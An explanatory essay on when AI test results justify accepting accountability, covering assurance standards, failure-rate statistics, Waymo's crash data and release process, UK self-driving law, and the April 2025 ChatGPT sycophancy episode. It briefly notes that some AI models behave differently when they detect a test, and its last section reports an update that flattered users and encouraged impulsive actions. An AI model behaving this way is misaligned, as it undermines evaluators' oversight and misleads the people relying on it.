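# Testing AI systems and answering for them: when test results are enough to accept accountability

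## Testing, assurance and accountability: the terms

Organisations test AI systems before releasing or using them. Most of this testing is behavioural, meaning that testers give a system inputs and judge its outputs or actions without examining its internal workings. Examples include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Accountability concerns who must explain and justify the decision to use a system, who can question them about it, and what consequences they may face. A good test result is relevant to that decision, but someone still has to make it and answer for it.

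Suppose an insurance company has built an assistant to answer customers' questions about their policies. The manager who runs the product has a report that the assistant passed 980 of 1,000 tests, a pass rate of 98%. The manager must decide whether to sign the release form.

The manager can't tell from that figure whether the 20 failures were clumsy sentences or wrong answers about flood cover. Failures can also be concentrated in one group of users. If 40 of the questions were in Spanish and all 20 failures were among them, the assistant failed half the Spanish questions and none of the others, but the pass rate is still 98%. The manager also has no figure for kinds of question that were not in the test set. A pass rate does not measure test coverage, which is the share of important situations, failure types and users that the tests sample.

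More and better testing would provide much of this information. The company would still have to decide which uses it is approving and how many wrong answers it will accept, and name someone to answer to the regulator if the approval turns out badly.

### Who answers, and to whom

The definition of accountability that best fits the manager's position comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complains that the word has become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and narrows it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation with an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

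Bovens treats all of these elements as necessary, including the last, the possibility of consequences. He argues that this possibility separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information", though some scholars consider reporting and debate enough. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish but still secures redress.

On this definition, publishing test results is not accountability. If the insurer puts its 98% on a web page, it has been transparent, which may help a forum later, but no particular body has examined the figure or can act on it. Applying the definition to companies needs some care, because Bovens was writing about European public authorities. A minister owes parliament an account as a matter of constitutional practice, whereas a software company may owe a member of the public no such account until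 a law, a contract or a regulator creates the forum. Companies that describe themselves as accountable may also mean something else by it. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call the organisation to account, and an organisation can have plenty of the virtue without the mechanism.

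Being accountable for harm is also different from causing it. The assistant might cause a customer's loss, but *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that algorithms are not moral or legal agents, so the organisations that design and deploy them must answer for the loss. Similarly, a director can be accountable for a junior employee's error. Working out what caused a failure is one part of holding someone to account. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who lists establishing facts and assigning causality alongside judging the reasons an actor gives and having the means to sanction.

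A job title such as "head of responsible AI" amounts to accountability only when someone can summon and question the person who holds it. Large organisations make this difficult through what Bovens calls the problem of many hands: many people contribute to a decision, and some have moved on by the time its results appear. He describes four ways for a forum to cope. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, start with whoever is at the top, pick any member to answer for the whole, or apportion blame by each person's actual contribution. He thinks the last is the most morally adequate. It also requires the most work to reconstruct what happened, and a signature on a release form is an easy way to reduce that work in advance.

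Legal liability is narrower than accountability. Courts are one of five kinds of forum that Bovens lists, along with political bodies, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and interest groups or the wider public. Some consequences don't require a court ruling. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career were ruined by publicity over allegations of nepotism. The insurance manager could likewise avoid legal liability and still face hard questioning from the board.

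### Claim, argument and evidence

When the forum asks "why did you think this was ready?", the manager needs a structured answer. Safety engineers use a safety case, which Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases came into use after accidents such as the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash, when European regulators moved away from checking compliance with prescriptive codes and made operators argue that their own systems were safe. The definitions in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* and from the safety consultancy Adelard differ from Kelly's mainly in the adjectives they use. All three tie safety to a particular application and environment because, as Kelly says, nobody can argue that something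 is safe in every context, even a house brick. AI laboratories have since adopted safety cases for their most capable models.

A safety case has three parts. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what people have observed. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. Kelly reviewed safety cases professionally and found that engineers tended to neglect the argument. They would supply hundreds of pages of fault trees without explaining how these related to safety. He warns that a document titled "Safety Case" may not actually be one.

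The manager's test report is in the same condition. It contains evidence: 980 passes and 20 failures. It contains no claim, unless "the assistant passes our tests" counts as one, and that isn't what customers will rely on. A usable claim would be something like "customers can act on the assistant's answers about home insurance without a person checking them". Between the 980 passes and that sentence lies a good deal of reasoning. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, break it down in a way that works well outside the military. Testers collect evidence from a particular system, under particular conditions, at particular sampled points, using particular measures, and it supports a claim about the system in use only as far as each of the four matches reality. For the insurer:

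- The version under test has to be the version customers will meet, with the same instructions and the same policy documents loaded. A supplier's update to the underlying model breaks the match.
- Testers may have typed short, clear questions one at a time. Customers ramble, paste in letters and come back the next day.
- A thousand questions drawn from last year's call log contain nothing about a product that launched this spring.
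- If "pass" means that the answer agreed with the policy wording, an answer can pass and still leave an ordinary reader with the wrong idea.

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the argument is the weakest part for agentic systems, meaning AI that pursues goals over many steps with tools and memory. An agent that retains information from past sessions is no longer quite the system that the testers saw, even if nobody has announced a change. An assistant that only answers questions and forgets each customer afterwards avoids some of this problem, but not the four mismatches above. Richard and colleagues' remedy is partly to claim less, because they think the documented record cannot support broad claims about a whole agentic system, while narrower claims remain achievable as methods mature. The insurer could likewise limit the release to home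 policies in English and send anything about a live insurance claim to a person.

The same paper separates three activities that are often all called "testing". Testing generates data, and evaluation is the judgement of that data against stated criteria. The determination to field a system, which the manager makes by signing, weighs that judgement together with need, cost and schedule. It usually falls to an authority outside the test organisation. A pass rate already includes a little evaluation, because somebody decided what counted as a pass.

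The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* allows engineers to start with the top claim and break it into parts until each part has evidence, or to start with existing evidence and arrange it under a claim. A manager who first sees the question when the report arrives has to start with the evidence. The company then risks ending up with a claim the tests happen to support and releasing the product for uses that need a different one.

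### What an audit adds

The manager might ask an outside firm for an audit. People in AI use that word for two quite different services, as the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit noted in *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021). One comes from financial auditing and checks a company's account of itself against rules. The other comes from research on discrimination and is a form of behavioural testing, in which auditors submit inputs and watch the outputs, for instance by sending in two equally good CVs under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. Assurance, in the accountants' sense, is justified confidence in a stated claim, reached by weighing evidence against set criteria. Test results can be part of that evidence.

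The general international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial statements is ISAE 3000. Its standard-setter, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, describes it in the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* as principles-based and meant for a broad range of subjects, so nothing in its design rules out an AI system. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the text as adopted in Malaysia, sets out the parts of an engagement, which would look like this for the insurer:

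| Part | Meaning under ISAE 3000 | The insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Whoever is responsible for the thing under examination | The insurance company |
| Practitioner | The person or firm that conducts the engagement | An outside assurance firm |
| Intended users | Those the practitioner expects to use the report | The board, a regulator, perhaps customers |
| Underlying subject matter | The phenomenon itself | How the assistant answers questions |
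| Criteria | The benchmarks for measuring or evaluating it | A written rule for a correct answer, and a maximum error rate |
| Subject matter information | The result of applying the criteria | The company's statement that the assistant meets them |
| Evidence | Information the practitioner uses to reach a conclusion | Test records, the firm's own tests, interviews, complaint logs |
| Assurance report | A written conclusion with its basis, signed and dated | The firm's opinion |

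The practitioner cannot also be the responsible party or an intended user, and the responsible party cannot be the only user. Therefore, even a product team that carefully checks its own work for its own use is not producing assurance in this sense.

Assurance depends mostly on the criteria, which have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably affect the users' decisions, and reliable criteria let different practitioners get reasonably consistent results. The standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. Both measures are sensible, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same shop. Vague descriptions of expectations, such as "The assistant should be helpful and accurate", do not qualify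 as criteria. Sustainability reporting now has its own assurance standard, in force for reporting periods from 15 December 2026 according to FM magazine's *IAASB withdraws one standard after approval of broader one*. But CISAC's *Mind the Gap* describes the frameworks for AI audits and the accreditation of auditors as "still evolving".

ISAE 3000 also distinguishes assurance from a more limited service, the agreed-upon procedures engagement. There the client and the firm agree in advance which checks the firm will run, and the firm reports what it found without drawing a conclusion. "The assistant passed 980 of 1,000 tests" is this kind of report. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner decides what work to do, must do more if something looks wrong, and must state a conclusion at the end.

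That conclusion can give either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the assistant complied, in all material respects, with the criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, and may examine fewer items or rely more on questions to staff and less on testing the company's controls. The conclusion is worded negatively, along the lines of "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company's statement is wrong, and the report must warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable-assurance engagement.

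According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified, so a 98% pass rate does not translate into 98% assurance or any other percentage. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test selectively and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. A firm that cannot find enough evidence for a reasonable-assurance conclusion may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. It must qualify its conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. Criteria that are unsuitable for one kind of assurance are also unsuitable for the other.

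The insurer remains responsible for the assistant even if it gets a clean opinion at the higher level of assurance. The assurance report has to identify the responsible party and describe its responsibilities separately from the practitioner's. The practitioner must not date the report until there is evidence that people with the recognised authority have taken responsibility for the information in it. Whoever made the measurement needs their own reasonable basis for it and cannot rely on the prospect of an outside report instead. The assurance firm is solely responsible for its conclusion, even if it relied on a machine-learning specialist to reach it.

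This division makes practical sense. The firm examined evidence up to a certain date and has no duty to carry out further procedures after it, while the insurer can see next month's complaints and switch the assistant off. If a clean opinion transferred responsibility to the firm, the firm would also have a stake in the system's reputation, which would make its next opinion less credible.

### The document the manager would sign

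An accountability artifact is a document in which a named party makes a claim about a system, states the claim's evidence and limits, and agrees to answer for it. The form on the manager's desk can be one, or it can be just a signature line. A safety case can also serve as one if somebody signs it on those terms. An accountability artifact needs at least six items, shown here with entries the insurer might make.

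1. A claim that someone could show to be false. "Fewer than one answer in 100 will lead a customer to a wrong decision about cover."
2. The scope. "Version 3.2, home insurance, questions in English, on our own website." Kelly expects a safety case to identify the system version, the specific exclusions and the period for which the argument holds.
3. The evidence, with the argument that connects it to the claim. "Of 1,000 questions sampled from the call log, 20 failed, and three of those were errors about cover. We compared the sample with this year's calls and found the same mix of topics."
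4. The known gaps. "We have not tested conversations longer than five exchanges."
5. The conditions that end its validity. "A new model from the supplier, a change in policy wording, or a monthly check that finds more than one serious error in 100."
6. The signatory. "The head of customer products, who can stop the release and reports on it to the board's risk committee."

The test report supplies most of the third entry and, if its writers were candid, some of the fourth. People have to decide the rest. Richard and colleagues propose defined expiry conditions and an assigned owner for uncertainty that no test can remove. These correspond to the last two entries. Without an expiry condition, people tend to start applying an approval for version 3.2 to version 4.

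Such documents give a forum something definite to question: a claim to compare with events, and a list of gaps the signatory admits to having known about. Sceptics can fairly object that organisations can easily turn them into ritual. A manager who lacks the power to refuse may sign whatever arrives, and even a well-argued document changes nothing if no forum examines it.

In AI, much of the idea goes back to the internal-audit framework that Raji and colleagues at Google and the Partnership on AI published in 2020. They observed that outside auditors usually arrived after a system had already affected people, and could see only its outputs. They proposed that a dedicated team inside the company audit the system before launch, in five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents. By the time testing begins, the auditors should have an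 ethical review of the intended use, a social impact assessment, a map of who contributed what, and an analysis of how the system might fail. After testing, they and the engineers write a plan for reducing the risks. The whole record goes into an "algorithmic design history file", modelled on the file that makers of medical devices must keep, and is summarized in a report.

Raji and colleagues describe two hypothetical clients whose cases show why they wanted so much documentation around the tests. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse. The auditors find that the booth works less well for some groups, and the company can go ahead once it has retrained the model on more diverse data and let users choose whether to switch the feature on. In the screening case, a child whose abuse is missed may die and a false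 alarm may break up a family, and the company may stall or cancel the project. Raji and colleagues argue that choosing between those two kinds of error is a question about values that error rates cannot settle, and that metrics should not become ends in themselves. They leave open how close to parity a classifier must come if it performs unequally across groups, but suggest that the field might develop thresholds, as safety engineering has.

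They acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and that the exercise can turn into reputation management. The summary report gives the audit team's evaluation to inform a decision by the company's leaders. Outsiders can question that decision only if the company shows them the file or a law gives them the right to see it.

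## Driverless cars: how far test miles support a release

Developers of driverless cars have data from hundreds of millions of miles, compared with the insurance manager's thousand test questions, and US regulators require them to report their crashes. Driving is therefore a good case for examining how much extensive testing can establish, and the same arithmetic applies to a chatbot.

### What a clean record allows

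If a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A trial could be a mile of driving or a conversation. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 without a failure, so passing 100 trials is poor evidence that a system fails less often than that.

To find out how bad the system could still be, raise p until a clean record would be a surprise. By convention, that means a 5% chance:

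- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. So after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The true rate may be much lower, even zero. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would complete n trials without a failure less than one time in 20.

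In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to drive without a death just to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

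Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% either way would require about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety".

If a chatbot passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At 100 million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 30,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million tests without a failure. A single failure among the 10,000 tests raises the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000, or 47,000 failures a day. A company might accept that many failures if the answers were merely clumsy, but hardly if they put someone in danger.

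### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that test conditions resemble those of use, and that the system stays the same, but real testing often violates all three assumptions.

Test prompts are rarely independent. If testers write 500 prompts and generate 20 paraphrases of each, a chatbot that handles one paraphrase will probably handle the other 19. The 10,000 tests may then provide little more evidence than 500 independent ones, and with n = 500 the limit is 600,000 failures a day. Test miles also aren't independent when a car drives the same quiet road a thousand times.

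Test conditions also differ from use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) stresses that test cases must be statistically representative of what the software will meet in operation, and that the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. This is difficult for a chatbot partly because some users look for inputs that make it fail, and a random sample of ordinary conversations doesn't represent those inputs. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test.

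Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no bound on how much worse a bad repair can make a system. Taken strictly, this means every update sets the mile count n back to zero. A car with a small software change is not a complete unknown, but counting its old miles requires an argument about how similar the two versions are, which the old miles can't supply.

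### Claims too strong to test

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, where the required failure rates are extremely low. Their best-known example is a limit for civil aircraft of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They calculate that even this limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

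Bayesian reasoning starts from an observer's belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand failure-free hours justify even odds on the next thousand. Even odds on a billion hours require a billion failure-free hours, which would take one machine about 114,000 years, or 1,000 identical machines 114 years.

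Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining faults rarely cause one. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

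An observer could start with more than ignorance, of course. Littlewood and Strigini go through the other kinds of evidence and find most of them weaker than engineers hope:

- If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier products, and the observer knew nothing about it before, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure.
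- Two teams can write separate versions of a program so that one covers for the other. But some inputs are hard for everybody, so the versions fail together more often than independent ones would.
- A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Combining all this with a long test without failures helps, though in their view not dramatically. Someone who needs a system with a median life of a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, must already more or less believe it will meet that requirement before the test begins.

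One good reply to this pessimism is that no real observer starts out knowing nothing about the car's safety. A researcher who had reworked RAND's problem with colleagues addressed this in a December 2025 message to a safety engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The researcher wrote that nobody would develop a car without "abundant precautions", and that the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The researcher also conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the confidence people start with.

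Simulation is another way to get more evidence. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made enormous numbers of simulated tests possible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment can be trusted and whether the "oracle", the procedure that decides if an output was correct, can recognise a failure. They also denied having set the fixed numerical limit often attributed to them; what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

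The most practical reply for cars is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that seat belts and airbags will keep preventing crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. On RAND's figures, about a million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers meet.

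Bishop's shortcut also depends on the assumption that crashes lead to deaths at about the same rate as before. A driverless fleet could have far fewer minor crashes and still have a rare fault that causes a terrible one. Whether the assumption holds depends partly on the kinds of crash the cars have, and there is now a lot of data on those.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports in *Safety Impact* that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Most of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with fewer in Austin and Atlanta.

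The study retrospectively compares crash rates. Waymo uses the crashes it must report to the federal road safety regulator for its own cars, and police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the same counties for human drivers. The human figures cover only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo then reweights them towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. The study counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was inside or outside the Waymo.

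Waymo plots its 95% confidence intervals as error bars. The intervals below apply Waymo's Poisson method to the approximate crash counts behind its results and treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
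| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

Sampling error cannot explain differences this large. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier Waymo comparison, by Kusano and colleagues, that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The reduction has barely changed since then, although the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold.

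The intervals account only for chance, so the quality of the baseline matters more than their width. Many human crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that a federal study estimates go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

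The human baseline also varies a great deal by city. Waymo's injury crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction in injury crashes is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Anyone predicting the reduction in a new city needs to know the human crash rate there.

The human drivers with whom driverless cars are compared include drunk and distracted drivers, and drivers of old cars. Insurance data can account for the old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. There is no equivalent comparison with sober, attentive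 drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

The record is strong enough to show that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on ordinary streets in these cities, but several other questions remain open.

Waymo says it has too few miles to analyse deaths separately, and includes them with serious injuries. At the national rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have none over that distance about one time in 20, so even a record with no deaths would be only borderline evidence that a fleet is less deadly than human drivers. The serious-injury result is also sensitive to a few cases. Waymo leaves a case out of that category until it gets the police report, and three more serious-injury crashes would cut the reduction from 95% to about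 90%.

Researchers also cannot infer the number of deaths from the number of crashes with much confidence, because Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. Waymo's figures show 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the human benchmark and nearly half of Waymo's total. If these crashes are milder on average, Waymo may well have fewer deaths per crash, but Bishop's assumption that the ratio of deaths to crashes is stable no longer looks reliable.

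Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison on freeways, and the cities it serves have no appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a similar reservation because the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. The results also pool every software version since driverless service began. Waymo correctly defends this as normal practice in road safety research, but the 271.3 million miles were not all driven by the version that a passenger rides in today.

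Waymo says it judges whether a release is safe enough beforehand, by another process, and uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process works. It does not present these results as proof that a release is safe enough.

### How Waymo approves a release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe that process. All of them work for Waymo. "Absence of unreasonable risk" is the car industry's standard definition of safety, and the claim behind each release is that a particular combination of hardware and software meets it, for a particular use in particular places. Reviewers consider twelve criteria:

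| Criterion | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement has passed its checks |
| Collision avoidance testing | Results in conflicts that other road users start, against a reference driver |
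| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Situations that could cause grave injuries, and how often new ones turn up |
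| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each reported bug |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, including decisions to suspend them |

Only some of the release criteria depend on driving performance. Others concern whether engineers have finished their analyses and how well they did them. Driving tests provide much of the evidence, but often in forms that don't require many miles. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, a 2022 Waymo paper, describes tests of urgent situations in which another road user does something surprising. Waymo compares its system with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. This standard is tougher than matching the average motorist, and testers can apply it because they choose the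 situations and need no mileage data. The high severity assessment also helps show whether the tests cover enough situations. If reviewers keep discovering new kinds of dangerous situation, the tests have probably missed others.

Three groups take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or refuses the release and is accountable for the whole process. It also approves the targets before each evaluation cycle begins, so a team cannot quietly lower a target after seeing its score.

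A separate team writes Waymo's safety case, the argument that the approval process is sound. Certified safety experts lead the team, and its members neither develop nor run the methods they describe. Another internal reviewer then checks their work for bias.

The company combines the twelve results qualitatively to reach a decision, because adding up such different risks in numbers "is not currently achievable", according to Favarò and colleagues. No criterion outranks the others, and failing one seldom blocks a release, although single events have done so in the past. The targets rest largely on expert judgement. People also have to judge which data from earlier versions are still relevant to the new one, because the miles alone cannot show that the versions are similar enough.

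The Safety Board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude driving in dense fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage or allow more miles in one city than another. This is a sensible response to the 3/n problem. Suppose a new version has driven 3 million test miles without a certain kind of failure, so the upper limit on the failure rate is one per million miles. If the board allows 100,000 miles in the first stage, the expected number of such failures is at most 0.1. Staff can compare the early results with the predictions before the board allows more miles.

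An outsider would find it hard to challenge the decision. The paper contains no targets or benchmarks. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on minimum ones, but only after they have settled which measures to use. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should make its case for deployment. Everyone in the chain of approval works for the company, including the independent reviewer. Outside the company, the federal regulator can investigate, and according to a Waymo filing with California's utilities commission, the state's motor vehicle department approved the company's operating area in November 2025. But the public cannot tell from what Waymo has published how close the latest release came to missing a target.

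### The UK's authorised company

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the Secretary of State for Transport decide whether a car may drive itself, and makes a company answer for its driving afterwards. The minister can authorise a vehicle that, in their opinion, passes a "self-driving test", which requires it to travel safely and legally with nobody watching the road ready to intervene. The authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the vehicle can do this, so a car could qualify for one city and not for another.

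Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test after authorisation. The company must be of good repute and good financial standing, and competent to meet its obligations. A public register will record its name.

The Act meets most of Bovens's definition of accountability. The minister is the forum, and can require the company to hand over documents or make particular staff available for interview. Giving false or misleading information in response to a formal demand is an offence. The minister can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, fails a requirement or no longer passes the test, and can suspend it on suspicion while making enquiries. The company can appeal. Regulations may also require the company to nominate an individual,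 with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it provides.

Some authorised features will need a "user-in-charge", someone in a position to take control. Under the part of the Act titled *Criminal Liability for Vehicle Use* (2024), this person generally commits no offence because of how the car drives while the feature is engaged. If a car doesn't need a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must deal with problems during the journey, and the authorised company still answers for the driving.

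A statement of safety principles sets out how safe the car has to be. Under the Act, ministers must frame it to secure a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's consultation on a draft of the statement, explains that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It cites Waymo's results over 56.7 million miles as evidence that current driverless cars can beat the average, but cautions that the results come from one operator outside the UK.

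Crash statistics of that kind cannot show that a car meets the British standard, because nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers. The UK government proposes to assess behaviour instead, such as how a car anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules and interacts with other road users. Examiners can test these things before a release, much as they do with learner drivers. The government also considers that cars that behave in these ways will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. Passing the tests would not establish this, because a car could drive well for an examiner and still have a rare fault that no examination would reveal. A draft United Nations regulation would partly address this problem by requiring manufacturers to submit a structured safety case and monitor cars in service. The government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries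 adopted it.

Most of this arrangement is not yet operating:

- Permits for automated passenger services have been available in law since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*.
- Consultation on ten draft safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027.
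- Restrictions on marketing a car as self-driving start on 7 January 2027, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* reports.

Crash rates and driving tests do not cover all the questions involved in granting a passenger permit. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers several criteria for consenting to a service, including road danger, congestion, access for disabled people, passengers' personal safety and how the cars behave around emergency services. However, a permit does not make a company an authorised self-driving entity. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles, so until then no company in Britain holds the responsibility of such an entity.

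## The ChatGPT update of April 2025: good test results, wrong release

The developers of a chatbot have to decide what counts as a failure before they can test for it. With driverless cars, a crash is clearly a failure, and people argue instead about how many miles a car must cover before its record means much. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in tests and pleased the users who tried it, then withdrew it days later because it flattered people.

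The update changed GPT‑4o, ChatGPT's default model, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Most of the story comes from OpenAI's own accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* of 29 April and the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) of 2 May. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

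### How the update passed

OpenAI adjusts a model's behaviour by training it on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals are based on whether an answer is correct or safe, and others on whether users like it. The weight engineers give each signal shapes how the model behaves.

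The April update combined changes involving feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes rate an agreeable answer above a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model then went through several checks:

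| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on fixed sets of tasks | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test, comparing users of the new and old versions | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
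| Hands-on sessions with expert staff, known as "vibe checks" | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it was off |

Some of these results come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and one that staff came to call HH won the A/B test.

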